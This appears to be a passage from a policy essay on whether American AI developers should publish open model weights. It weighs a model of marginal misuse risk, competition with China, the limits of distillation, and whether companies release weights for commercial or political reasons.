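Commey's work shows how this happens. Suppose a model would give an attacker an amount *q* of useful ability. If the developer withholds the model, the attacker may still find a substitute through theft, distillation or another developer's release. Let λ be the rate at which such attackers find substitutes. The chance that an attacker still has no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, so publishing the model increases the attacker's expected ability at that point by *q*e<sup>−λt</sup>.

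Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers. At that rate, 39% of them would still lack a substitute after a year, and publishing would add 39% of *q* on average. If new open models doubled the rate, publishing would add only 15% of *q*. If an equally good free model already exists and the attacker can run it, publishing another adds nothing. The developer can then expect less blame for misuse, which increases its net gain from publishing.

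Competition with China makes further weight releases easier to justify, because developers can cite models that China has not released yet. They may be right that China will release a comparable model anyway, but even a few months' delay can give defenders useful time.

The argument also depends on who can run the existing models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, according to Commey, so an amateur with a laptop couldn't run it. A much smaller American model with the same abilities would help that amateur a great deal but add little for a state-backed hacking group. A developer that compares only benchmark scores would miss this difference.

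It is unclear how much the ratchet has affected releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss after Alibaba had released a model with a higher score on Epoch AI's index, which is consistent with the ratchet. But market pressure could also explain the release, because OpenAI could not have earned much from a model that was worse than a free one. A public record of how companies judged the risk before each release would help distinguish the two explanations.

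### Why the same framing supports secrecy

If the most advanced American models are a national asset in the competition with China, publishing their weights gives China that asset too. Mladenovic and colleagues designed their race model for countries as well as companies. If the United States is ahead and cares only about its lead over China, it should publish a model only if American developers would gain more from it than Chinese ones. Chinese companies might gain a great deal, because the weights would spare them the training that American chip controls are meant to make difficult.

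In a July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that China has limited chip production and cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He was arguing for chip controls, not for keeping American weights secret. But if he is right about chips, the weights of the best American model would be among the most useful things a Chinese developer could get.

Publishing a frontier model may give Chinese developers more than distillation does, even if they already obtain much of this ability that way. Taboga gives a reason to think that copying answers is a poor substitute for having the weights. A model trained to imitate another is trained mostly on situations that the original handled well, so it may not have learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in a 100-step task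 is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Someone who downloads the original's weights also gets its ability to recover. Taboga doesn't consider the point decisive, and a Chinese developer can also train its distilled model further.

Uren (2026) argues that efforts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as well as the US government hoped, and that it should now concentrate on better American alternatives. This is a good argument for building open models that companies want to use, but it doesn't show that the United States should release the weights of its most advanced models.

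The disagreement is partly about what the United States is competing for. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter argued that American leadership would be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether the country built an open ecosystem that reached every sector. On that view, releasing weights helps the United States even if China learns from them. If the competition is over military or scientific ability, the same release might hurt the United States. The Action Plan included both aims, calling for American open models to become global standards and for an end to free-riding by adversaries.

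A government could try to satisfy both aims by encouraging companies to publish models slightly better than the best free Chinese ones and to keep anything more advanced closed. American models would have a good chance of winning users, and Chinese developers would learn little. This would also suit companies that sell access, since they could keep their best models closed. Commey notes a remaining drawback: American support for open models can help defenders at home while giving people abroad substitutes sooner.

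The compromise may not last. If Chinese developers respond with a slightly better model, American companies would have to publish a still better one to regain the lead. Each country might be willing to take every small step, but the steps together could bring free models close to the frontier much sooner than either intended. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial but the later strategic effects complex. Openness calls for caution partly because it can narrow the gap between competitors, which makes a developer that pauses for safety work more likely to lose its lead.

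### Would companies have done the same anyway?

The strongest evidence that American companies would release the weights of large models without federal encouragement is that many, including Meta and Nvidia, did so before the Action Plan. Zuckerberg's reasons in 2024 were mostly commercial. Taboga explains later American releases without reference to federal policy. He compares them with the software industry's response to free software, when Microsoft went from opposing Linux to selling services that ran on it.

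Companies' patriotic explanations are also weak evidence of their motives. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the July letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft, which owns a stake in OpenAI, is at best a partial exception. According to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would secure their own market position by persuading the White House to act. Appealing to American leadership was an obvious way to persuade the same officials.

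Arguments about American leadership could persuade officials not to restrict open weights, even if the people making those arguments do not believe them. Companies would then remain free to release weights for commercial reasons. The arguments may therefore have done more to prevent restrictions than to cause releases. This is hard to establish, because in 2024 NTIA had already advised against restrictions for other reasons.

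Commercial and political pressure to release weights are difficult to separate because strong Chinese models produce both. DeepSeek's R1 put pressure on American companies' prices, and within a week President Trump called it a wake-up call. Release dates alone do little to separate the two causes. OpenAI published gpt-oss 13 days after the AI Action Plan but had been preparing the model for much longer.

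Comparing companies or markets would be more useful. The French developer Mistral competes with the same free Chinese models as American companies do, but has less to gain from the US government. If it changed its release policy in the same way as similar American companies, market pressure would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also look at types of AI for which there is no good free Chinese model. American companies that release weights for those types give up more revenue, so the framing, or some other benefit, would have to be worth more to them.

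If Beijing restricted the release of Chinese frontier models, that might provide an even better test of why American companies publish weights. The companies would face less competition from free models, while talk of a contest with China would probably continue. If they then began to keep similar models closed, that would suggest that free rivals had been their main reason for publishing. If they continued to publish, the result would be harder to interpret, because adoption is worth more to a developer with fewer open competitors.

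Internal documents would give the most direct evidence. The House committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere about why they used Chinese models. The committees could ask Meta and OpenAI for documents on how they decided what to publish, including estimates of lost revenue and any discussion of what the US government might offer in return.
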